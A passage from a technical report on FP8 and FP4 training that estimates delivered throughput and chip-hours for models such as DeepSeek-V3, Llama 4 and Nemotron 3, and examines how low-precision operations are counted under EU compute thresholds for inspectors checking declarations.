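The formula is approximate. Multiplications with block-wise scaling don't quite double in speed, which makes f look smaller than the real share of multiplication. FP8 can also save time outside the multiplications, which makes f look larger. DeepSeek sends tokens to their experts in FP8, which halves the data sent to the experts, and the memory FP8 frees up can reduce the need to recompute activations. Memory may also explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained only 13% from FP8 on the GB300. That chip has more memory than the GB200, so its BF16 run was already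 faster and had less to gain from smaller values.

### DeepSeek-V3's delivered rate

DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2.664 million H800-hours, out of 2.788 million for all of its training. The delivered rate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3600) = 343 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip

DeepSeek's training run achieved 35% of the H800's dense BF16 peak, which is 17% of its dense FP8 peak and 9% of its sparse FP8 peak. An inspector who assumed 40% of the dense FP8 peak would expect the run to take 1.15 million chip-hours, less than half the actual number. Over the same 54 days, the inspector would expect DeepSeek to need about 890 chips instead of the 2,048 it used.

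Assuming 40% of the BF16 peak gives about 1,770 chips, which is much closer to the actual number even though the run used FP8. DeepSeek-V3 trained at almost the same rate as Llama 3.1 405B, which reached 342 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16 on chips with the same peaks. FP8 roughly made up for the inefficiency of a mixture-of-experts model. If FP8 made DeepSeek's run 1.28 times as fast, as in NVIDIA's GB200 test, the same run in BF16 would have delivered about 268 TFLOP/s per chip and taken 3.4 million chip-hours.

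DeepSeek's later paper provides a check on the chip-hours. Its 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, and at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.667 million chip-hours. This is closer to the published 2.664 million than expected, because a real run normally loses some time to failures and restarts. The published figure is also exactly 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek probably multiplied a rounded speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours in its logs. If so, the actual chip-hours were somewhat higher and the delivered rate was somewhat below 343 TFLOP/s.

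The rates also agree once both use the same FLOP count per token. At 272.8 billion tokens per day, the simple rule, which counts 222 billion FLOP per token, gives 342 TFLOP/s per chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 385 TFLOP/s because it counts 250 billion FLOP per token.

### Llama 4

Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters, in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a speed of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU. If the GPUs were H100s, which Meta used for the smaller Llama 4 models, that is 39% of the dense BF16 peak and 20% of the dense FP8 peak.

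Behemoth was still training when Meta announced it, so there is no final chip-hour count. Meta describes a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. One pass through 30 trillion tokens would take 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 390 TFLOP/s per chip, that is 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days on 32,000 chips. An inspector who assumed that each chip ran at 40% of its dense FP8 peak would calculate that only 15,800 chips were needed to finish in the same time. The real run would take longer than 48 days if 390 TFLOP/s is the speed only during smooth training, which it may be.

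Meta disclosed total hours for two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's figures, lists 5.0 million H100-hours and about 40 trillion tokens for Scout, and 2.38 million H100-hours and about 22 trillion for Maverick.

| Run | Delivered rate (TFLOP/s) | Share of dense BF16 peak | Share of dense FP8 peak | Basis |
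|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 343 | 35% | 17% | Published hours |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 390 | 39% | 20% | Speed stated by Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 262 | 26% | 13% | Published hours |
| Llama 4 Scout | 227 | 23% | 11% | Published hours |

Meta describes FP8 as part of its approach to training Llama 4 but names the format only for Behemoth, so the two smaller models may have used BF16 for some or all of their training. Scout's low rate may also come partly from its training sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, because the simple rule leaves out attention.

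In NVIDIA's FP8 benchmarks, each H100 processes 4,239 tokens per second for Scout and 4,602 for Maverick, or about 432 and 469 TFLOP/s by the simple rule. Meta's training runs for the same designs delivered a little over half of that throughput.

### What benchmarks can tell an inspector

Benchmarks measure how a chip performs with well-tuned software and no interruptions. For mixture-of-experts models, NVIDIA also forces the software to divide tokens evenly among the experts, which real training doesn't guarantee. The results are therefore better used as upper limits than as forecasts.

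Throughput also depends heavily on the model. In NVIDIA's June 2026 results for MXFP8 on the GB300, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 2,403 TFLOP/s per chip and DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648. The August edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a newer and smaller model, at 748. Llama's throughput is more than three times DeepSeek-V4 Flash's on the same chip and in the same format.

Software matters almost as much. On DeepSeek-V3, the GB200 ran at 606 TFLOP/s in 2025 and reaches 1,292 with the June 2026 software, more than double. The newer chip reaches 1,648, only 28% more. NVIDIA presents the 1,648 as a world record and compares it with the 606, so its gain of nearly three times in one chip generation includes the gain from software. An inspector checking a run from 2025 should not use a benchmark from 2026.

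Comparing FP8 and BF16 results from different editions is risky for the same reason. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, processed 71% more tokens per second on the GB300 in MXFP8 in June 2026 than in BF16 earlier that year. Its reported TFLOP/s rose more, from 526 to 1,081, because NVIDIA had also started to count about 20% more operations per token. Newer software must also account for some of the 71% gain.

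A change in counting method can even reverse a comparison. For Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, NVIDIA's 2025 results list 840 TFLOP/s at 320 tokens per second. The June 2026 results list 822 TFLOP/s at 326 tokens per second, so the chips processed tokens faster even though the reported TFLOP/s fell. The operations per token suggest that NVIDIA counted the full attention grid in 2025 and only the lower triangle in 2026. Inspectors can avoid the problem by multiplying the tokens per second by 6N themselves.

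The June 2026 result works out to 792 TFLOP/s per chip, or 40% of the H100's dense FP8 peak. The estimate of 16,200 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days assumes the same utilisation. To finish on that schedule, a developer would have to match the utilisation of NVIDIA's tuned benchmark for three months, on about sixteen times as many chips and without losing any time.

The developer in the earlier example declared 20,000 H100s for that run. Each chip would have to average 643 TFLOP/s, which is 65% of the dense BF16 peak or 32% of the dense FP8 peak. That speed would be demanding but possible for a large dense model trained in FP8, since it is below NVIDIA's benchmark. If the model were a mixture of experts, the speed would be about 1.6 times what Meta reported for Behemoth, and the inspector would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

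## FP4 training and the chip-hours it saves

Most of the public evidence on FP4 training comes from NVIDIA, whose Blackwell chips have a dense FP4 peak four or six times their BF16 peak. Measured gains are much smaller. In most tests, FP4 training is about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as BF16 training, which saves between a third and two-fifths of the chip-hours. For one of NVIDIA's mixture-of-experts models, FP4 training is only 2% to 4% faster than 8-bit training.

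### The NVFP4 recipe

NVIDIA's recipe broadly follows FP8 training, except that the software converts the inputs of all three matrix multiplications in a linear layer to NVFP4. Other work, such as attention comparisons and weight updates, still runs in BF16 or FP32. With these steps alone, NVIDIA's test models diverged early, meaning the loss rose and did not recover, so *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds several safeguards.

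The most important technique is to keep about 15% of the linear layers in a higher-precision format, mostly at the end of the network, where FP4 causes the largest errors in the weight gradients. In a 12-billion-parameter model with 62 blocks of layers, NVIDIA kept the first two blocks and the last eight in BF16. That was cautious, since training also converged with only the last four blocks in BF16.

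Two-dimensional scaling makes each weight round to the same value in the forward and backward passes. An NVFP4 scale normally covers 16 values in a line, which must run in the direction in which the tensor cores add up products. The backward pass uses the transpose of the weight matrix, so each weight shares a block with different neighbours. Suppose a weight of 0.45 is in a block with a largest value of 0.6 in the forward pass and 3 in the backward pass. Ignoring the rounding of the scales themselves, the forward block has a scale of 0.1 and the weight becomes 0.4, while the backward block has a scale of 0.5 and the weight becomes 0.5. The gradients are then computed with slightly different weights from those used to make the prediction. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each square of 16 × 16 weights a single scale. Activations and gradients keep the finer blocks of 16, because inconsistency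 does less harm there.

Random Hadamard transforms spread out outliers by replacing a group of values with their sums and differences. In a version for four values, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, so the group can use a scale half as large. If the software transforms both inputs to a multiplication, the answer stays the same. For example, multiplying 8, 0, 0, 0 by 1, 2, 3, 4 and adding up the products gives 8. The transform turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 5, −1, −2, 0, and multiplying these by 4, 4, 4, 4 also gives a total of 8.

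The transform can also create an outlier, because it turns 4, 4, 4, 4 back into 8, 0, 0, 0. The recipe makes this less likely by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen positions in both inputs. If the second sign is flipped, the transform turns 4, −4, 4, 4 into 4, 4, −4, 4. NVIDIA transforms groups of 16 values, and only for the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. The other two multiplications use the weights, and transforming the weights would again make them round differently in the forward and backward passes.

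Stochastic rounding preserves small gradients. A scaled gradient of 0.1 would normally round to 0 every time, so even a steady run of such gradients would not change the weight. Stochastic rounding chooses between the two nearest FP4 values at random, with the nearer one more likely. It turns 0.1 into 0.5 a fifth of the time and into 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. Individual results are less accurate, though, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when NVIDIA rounded its weights or activations this way.

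To test the recipe, NVIDIA took the 12-billion-parameter model after 3.43 trillion tokens and continued training with one safeguard removed or reduced at a time. The loss got worse in every case.

### Ten trillion tokens of simulated FP4

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. The two models had similar scores on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model averaged 56.7% on coding tests, compared with 59.5% for the FP8 model, but NVIDIA suspects that this gap is partly noise.

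Switching to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens closed the gap in loss. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's computation in BF16.

This run provides no evidence about the speed of FP4 training. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which introduces a later family of models, the earlier work only simulated NVFP4. The software rounded values to FP4 and then multiplied them in BF16. An inspector who applied Blackwell's FP4 peak to such a run, assuming the same utilisation, would expect a quarter or a sixth of the chip-hours it needed.

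### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

The two larger Nemotron 3 models use real FP4 multiplications. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the simple rule, Ultra's pretraining took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

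Both models replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of earlier text. In Ultra, NVIDIA kept the last 16 of 108 layers in higher precision, along with the linear layers around attention and several other parts. It kept the output layers of the Mamba blocks in MXFP8 because, in a smaller model, up to 40% of the values there rounded to zero in NVFP4. A run that a developer calls "NVFP4" can therefore include matrix multiplications in three formats.

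NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with BF16 by copying Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switching each copy entirely to BF16, and training it on another 74 billion tokens. It did not train a complete BF16 version of the model. On average, the NVFP4 run's loss was less than 0.4% above that of the BF16 copies. Over the last 5 billion tokens, the gaps were 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%.

The 0.03% gap may understate the advantage of using BF16 from the start. Training diverged at around 16 trillion tokens in both formats, and the gap shrank as both models got worse. The branches also started from weights trained in NVFP4 and ran for 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the full run, so they only show how much a switch to BF16 lowers the loss in a short time.

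FP4 does not seem to have caused either of Ultra's two divergences. NVIDIA traced the first, at around 8 trillion tokens, to a change that summed some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. It never found the cause of the second, but switching to BF16 did not fix it. NVIDIA went back to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens and started lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) earlier. That discarded about a trillion tokens of training, or 5% of the final total, so an estimate of C from the published token count would miss the compute spent on them.

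### How far the recipe can change

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, with full BF16 runs of 1 trillion tokens. The final loss with its improved recipe, Mosaic NVFP4, was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, since repeated runs of the same recipe differed by at most about 0.06%.

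Mosaic replaces some of the original safeguards. Instead of using square weight blocks, it converts the already rounded weights a second time for the backward pass. It replaces stochastic rounding of the gradients with a method that has less error but is still correct on average. It still needs some layers in BF16, because the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in FP4.

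Short experiments are therefore poor evidence for long runs. In the same study, the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. An inspector should be sceptical if a developer claims to have run every layer of a large model in NVFP4 for trillions of tokens.

The chip-hours saved also depend on the choice of 4-bit format. In NVIDIA's 2025 tests, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, although the two formats have the same rated speed.

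### Measured training speed

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that Llama 3 8B trained on B200s at 1,165 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, 1,540 in MXFP8, and 1,850 in NVFP4 with the last four layers in BF16. The NVFP4 run was 1.59 times as fast as the BF16 run, although the chip's rated FP4 speed is four times its BF16 speed.

Two other papers report speed-ups for whole models. *Quartet II* (2026) measured speed-ups on B200s that rose from 1.48× for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68× for an 11-billion-parameter one. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 1.47× for an 8-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA's software and 2.02× with custom software.

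| Model | Chip | Compared with | Rated ratio | Measured speed-up | Chip-hours saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | B200 | BF16 | 4 | 1.59 | 37% | NVIDIA |
| 11B model | B200 | BF16 | 4 | 1.68 | 40% | *Quartet II* |
| Llama 3 8B, NVIDIA software | GB200 | BF16 | 4 | 1.47 | 32% | Hu |
| Llama 3 8B, custom software | GB200 | BF16 | 4 | 2.02 | 50% | Hu |
| Llama 3 70B | GB200 | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.28 | 22% | NVIDIA, April 2026 |
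| Llama 3 70B | GB300 | MXFP8 | 3 | 1.56 | 36% | NVIDIA, April 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | FP8 | 2 | 1.38 | 28% | NVIDIA, June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | FP8 | 3 | 1.35 | 26% | NVIDIA, June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | GB200 | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.02 | 2% | NVIDIA, August 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | GB300 | MXFP8 | 3 | 1.04 | 4% | NVIDIA, August 2026 |

Converting values to FP4 offsets part of the gain. For each tensor, the software must find the largest values, calculate the scales, and pack the data in one layout for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. NVFP4's tensor-wide scale adds a delay because the chip must scan the whole tensor before it can finish converting any block. Hu's software merges these steps, and one version also replaces the tensor-wide scale with scales for smaller tiles, which avoids this delay.

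Hu's results also show a trade-off between speed and loss. A custom MXFP4 version processed 37,200 tokens per second per chip but ended with a loss 2.11% above that of BF16. NVIDIA's software with four BF16 blocks processed 27,100 tokens per second but ended only 0.87% above the BF16 loss. These runs lasted at most 160 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues' all-FP4 model diverged only after about twice that many. It is too early to assume that a frontier developer could save half its chip-hours this way.

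The safeguards take time. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing the Hadamard transforms and moving 16 BF16 layers to FP4 made an 8-billion-parameter model 21.2% faster on a GB200. But the timings work out to only 1,024 tokens per step, far fewer than in normal training, and they leave out weight updates and communication between chips, so the slowdown from the safeguards could be quite different in a real run.

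A faster chip doesn't always gain more from FP4. Llama 3.1 405B gained slightly less on the GB300 than on the GB200, even though the GB300 has a higher rated ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed. NVIDIA reports a larger speedup of 1.73x for the same model on the GB300 with MaxText, another training program. That run used FP4 only in the feed-forward layers. Its FP4 speed was 3,633 TFLOP/s, almost the same as the 3,575 in the June benchmark, but its FP8 speed was only 2,103 TFLOP/s, compared with 2,646. Unless the two programs count operations very differently, the larger speedup comes mostly from the slower FP8 baseline.

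Nemotron 3 Super gains so little from FP4 that the format must speed up only a small part of each training step. If the multiplications done in FP4 ran at the full rated speed, they would account for only 4% to 6% of the MXFP8 step time, after subtracting any extra conversion work. In NVIDIA's April results for B200s, the model ran 11% slower in NVFP4 than in MXFP8, although NVIDIA also divided the model among the chips differently for the two formats.

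Some headline comparisons combine the effect of FP4 with other improvements. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 GB300s finished the Llama 3.1 405B test in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in 64.6 minutes with NVFP4. That was 1.9 times as fast as the previous FP8 entry. NVIDIA credited its gains in the same round to both NVFP4 and general software improvements, so the format alone probably doesn't account for the speedup.

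The fastest MLPerf run used more chip-hours than a slower run on fewer chips. The 512 GB300s used about 551 chip-hours. In June 2026, according to NVIDIA, 8,192 GB200s finished the test in 7.07 minutes, or 965 chip-hours. Some of the difference comes from the GB200 being a slower chip, but spreading a job over many more chips also tends to lower utilisation.

### Working out the chip-hours

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP would reach 40% of the dense BF16 peak on either a GB200 or a GB300. Both are rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s, so the run would take 27.8 million chip-hours in BF16. Suppose also that 60% of this time goes to multiplications that the developer can move to FP4, 10% to multiplications that can move to MXFP8, and 5% to multiplications that must stay in BF16. The other 25% goes to work outside matrix multiplication. If each multiplication speeds up by its full rated ratio, the chip-hours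 in millions are:

| Work | All in BF16 | GB200, mixed formats | GB300, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications moved to FP4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Multiplications moved to MXFP8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Multiplications left in BF16 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| **Total** | 27.8 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| **Chips for 90 days** | 12,900 | 6,400 | 5,800 |

The GB300's FP4 peak is 50% higher than the GB200's, but it reduces total chip-hours by only 10%. Work outside matrix multiplication takes more than half the time on the GB300.

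The multiplications moved to FP4 took 60% of the time in BF16 but take only 22% of the time in the finished GB300 run. If a developer reports the share of time spent in FP4, the inspector needs to know whether it is a share of the BF16 time or of the finished run's time. An inspector who mistook the 22% for a share of the BF16 time would expect FP4 to save less than a fifth of the original chip-hours, when it saves half.

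These totals are too low because they leave out the time spent converting values. With the measured speed-up of 1.59 for Llama 3 8B, the run would take 17.5 million chip-hours, or 8,100 GB200s for 90 days. Dividing the BF16 total by the rated ratio of four would give 3,200 GB200s for the same period. If the developer switched to BF16 for the last 18% of the tokens to recover the loss, the saving in chip-hours would fall from 37% to 30%.

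Benchmarks also show that 40% utilisation is unrealistic for the FP4 peak. On a GB300, it would mean 6,000 TFLOP/s per chip, and the run would need only 2,100 chips. NVIDIA's June benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about 3,430 TFLOP/s by the simple rule, which is 23% of the dense FP4 peak and 137% of the dense BF16 peak. Even at that speed, the run would need 3,700 chips.

No developer appears to have published the total chip-hours of a full FP4 pretraining run, so these estimates can't be checked the way DeepSeek-V3's FP8 figures can. NVIDIA lists only an MXFP8 speed for Ultra, 2,528 tokens per second on each GB200. At that speed, 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 million chip-hours. FP4 would barely reduce this total if Ultra gains as little from it as Super does. Discarded work and interruptions would increase the total. An inspector who assumed 40% of the GB200's dense FP4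 peak would expect about 460,000 chip-hours, roughly a fifth as many.

### FP4 values without FP4 arithmetic

In native FP4 training, the chip multiplies FP4 values directly. Quantisation-aware training instead aims to produce a model that works well in a small format after training. The software rounds the weights to FP4 during the forward pass so that the model learns to tolerate the rounding errors, but the chip may do the multiplication in BF16 or FP8. Because the rounding adds work, quantisation-aware training saves few or no chip-hours compared with ordinary training in the higher format.

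Doing the whole 10^26 FLOP run this way on GB300s, with BF16 multiplication, would still take at least 27.8 million chip-hours. An inspector who took "trained in FP4" to mean native FP4 might expect 12.5 million, and would then accept a declaration that left out 55% of the chips.

A model's release format doesn't show whether it was trained in FP4 either. NVIDIA pretrained Ultra in NVFP4 but released the base model in BF16, and it released the finished version of Super in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. A developer can also convert a model to FP4 after training with little loss of accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the BF16 and released NVFP4 versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super both score 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the BF16 version scores 24.4% and the NVFP4 version 22.1%.

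## Whether a low-precision operation should count as a full one

Training a model in FP4 takes as many operations as training it in BF16 on the same tokens, but the FP4 model is usually slightly worse. Under equal counting, every operation adds one to the training total, whatever its format. Under weighted counting, an FP4 operation would add less than one because the model learns less from it. The choice can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold, and it also matters to an inspector who infers a model's training compute from its performance.

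### Equal counting in the EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state in their annex on training compute that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP.

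Developers can count operations from the model's design or estimate them from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips rather than parameters, L is the duration in seconds, H is the chips' "peak theoretical performance" and U is their average utilisation. If a developer used several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each. The developer must judge the result to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate" and must document its assumptions. A developer that used exactly 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 and stay within the margin.

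The annex does not say whether H is a dense or a sparse peak, or which format's peak to use. Its example of a run of 370,000 H100-hours uses 989 TFLOP/s, and another uses 300 TFLOP/s for the A100, close to that chip's dense 16-bit peak of 312. The Commission probably had dense 16-bit peaks in mind, but a developer who read only the rule could choose any line of the datasheet:

| H100 peak used as H (at 50% utilisation) | TFLOP/s | Total for 370,000 chip-hours | Chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP |
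|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 5.6 million |
| BF16, sparse, or FP8, dense | 1,979 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 million |

The fourfold gap is far larger than the 30% margin, but it disappears if the developer measures U against the same peak. The Commission's examples, however, assume 50%, and copying that assumption can produce a large error. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple rule. Calculating from its 2.664 million chip-hours at 50% utilization would give 9.5 × 10^24 with the dense FP8 peak, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and 1.9 × 10^25 with the sparse FP8 peak, well over it.

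In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues use the datasheet peak for the format in which the model trained. If a run changes format, they use a separate peak for each phase. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

Their advice on sparsity is less clear. For the 2:4 pattern, they count only operations on non-zero weights and tell developers to "substitute the according peak FLOP performance". If that means the sparse peak, the hardware formula can give twice the right total. In an annex, they tell developers to adjust utilisation to reflect actual use, which would correct the error. It is simpler to use the dense peak and base utilisation only on the operations performed.

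### The legal total and the work the chips did

An inspector can't take C directly from a legal filing, because the Commission lets developers leave out recomputed activations, evaluations and failed experiments, all of which take chip time.

On the other hand, the total for a systemic-risk model includes the forward passes that generated any private synthetic data, even for samples the developer threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10. If the model that generates the data is the same size as the one being trained, generation takes 10 × 2N = 20N operations for each token kept, compared with 6N for training on that token, where N is now the number of parameters.

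Developers can run this generation in a low-precision format even if they train in BF16, and under equal counting each low-precision operation still counts as a full one. Erben and colleagues would not count the generation of reusable synthetic data at all. An inspector needs separate totals for generation and training because the two run at different speeds.

### Arguments for counting equally

Epoch AI also applies no multiplier for number format in its database of AI models. For older models that used integer arithmetic, it records integer operations instead. A small correction for quality would make little difference to the database's estimates, since even those labeled "confident" have a 90% range that extends a factor of three in either direction.

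Erben and colleagues defend counting a low-precision operation as a full one. They argue that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability when two models train with the same number of operations. Their example compares FP32 with FP16, so it provides little evidence about FP4.

The same study departs from this principle when it discusses BitNet, a type of model with one-bit weights. It suggests that the 6 in C = 6 × N × D could fall to as little as 0.16 because BitNet's arithmetic uses about 38 times less energy than 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^26 operations would then count as 2.7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, and the study's footnote gives the 0.16 in a formula for running a model, not for training one.

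Weighted counting would also require much more information. Nemotron 3 Ultra used three formats for its matrix multiplications, and in any low-precision matrix multiplication about half the operations are additions in a wider format. A regulator would need a weight for each kind of operation and records of how many of each kind the chips performed. Developers near a threshold would have a reason to classify as much work as possible as FP4.

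US thresholds also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but they explicitly include integer arithmetic. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 both set their threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. Read literally, it would let a developer who trained in INT8 leave most operations out of the count. Developers would have little reason to do this on NVIDIA's GB300, which runs INT8 at a thirtieth of its FP8 rate.

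The debate in Brussels in 2026 has been about the level of the compute threshold rather than how to count compute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. None of the July amendments to the AI Act described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns how to count compute, so the rule on equal counting appears to stand.

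### Precision scaling laws

The case for weighted counting comes from research on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a widely used one in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Researchers find E and the other constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

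Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended this formula to low-precision training. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the weights, the activations and the values that attention stores for earlier tokens to between 3 and 12 bits, separately and in combination. Rounding affected the loss in much the same way as making the model smaller, so they replaced N with an effective parameter count. For weights with P bits, it is:

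N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. If the activations and attention values are also in low precision, each contributes a similar factor. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 2 for all three. Each factor is then 0.86 at 4 bits and 0.98 at 8 bits, so a model with all three parts in 4 bits would learn like one with 65% as many parameters, and an 8-bit model like one with 95%.

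A regulator could in principle replace N with N_eff in C = 6 × N × D to get a weighted total. But Kumar and colleagues used integer formats and rounded values only in the forward pass, so their formula leaves out the damage that rounding does to gradients. They also warn that fitted constants can vary drastically with small differences in implementation, and present the form of the law as their contribution.

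Later studies also changed the form of the formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted low-bit floating-point training poorly. It also found that training on more data can eventually make a low-precision model worse, which a fixed reduction in N cannot explain. *QuEST* (2025) replaced the exponential with a separate multiplier for each precision, fitted for a particular training method. With its own method, the best trade-off was at around 4 bits, lower than Kumar and colleagues found.

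*Quartet* (2025), a paper on FP4 training, treats rounding in the forward pass as reducing the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass as reducing the effective number of tokens. It fitted these penalties to models with 30 million to 200 million parameters, and also tested one with 7 billion. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so applying the penalties to it would be a large extrapolation.

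Researchers still use effective parameter counts. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits an effective parameter count for models with low-precision weights. It includes the scale factors in the number of bits, so 4-bit values with an 8-bit scale for every 16 values would count as 4.5 bits each. But theory offers little guidance on what the penalty for low precision should be. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still "predominantly empirical".

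The penalty also depends on the training recipe. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) found that rounding did the most damage in the multiplication that produces the weight gradients. When all three multiplications ran in MXFP4, the only fix that restored stable training was a Hadamard transform without random sign flips. The paper warns that this result for Llama 3.1 8B may not apply to other models.

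How much an FP4 operation should count can depend on the precision used later in the run. Switching NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed its loss gap, so the FP4 operations before the switch would count almost fully. The same operations would count for less in the run that stayed in NVFP4 to the end.

### How much compute a loss gap represents

Nemotron 3 Ultra's average loss gap of less than 0.4% sounds negligible. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a small gap can represent a lot of training. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or about 10^26 FLOP, they give:

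L = 0.043 + 0.067 + 1.69 = 1.80

More compute can reduce only the first two terms, which total 0.11. A gap of 0.4% of the whole loss is 0.0072, or 6.5% of the 0.11. Doubling compute by increasing parameters and tokens equally would reduce the 0.11 by only about 10%. By this law, an FP4 run with a 0.4% gap used about 1.5 times as much compute as a BF16 run would have needed to reach the same loss. For a 1% gap, the factor is 2.7.

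Other scaling laws imply very different compute factors. In Kaplan and colleagues' law, loss is proportional to C^−0.05 and has no irreducible part, so a 0.4% gap in loss corresponds to a compute factor of 1.004^20, or 1.08. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got an irreducible loss of 1.82. That leaves less loss for extra compute to reduce, so closing each gap takes more compute.

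| Scaling law | Compute factor for a 0.4% gap | Compute factor for a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.9 | 4.2 |

All three laws come from runs much smaller than 10^26 FLOP, and at that scale a small error in the irreducible loss has a large effect. The higher factors also fit poorly with some test scores. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the 1.5% loss gap between NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 and FP8 models corresponds to a factor of two in compute, but the models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro. Their scores on coding tests differed more.

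Developers can avoid the conversion by measuring how much extra training a format needs. In NVIDIA's tests, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, which is a direct estimate of that extra training, at least for the model tested.

### Which estimates need an adjustment

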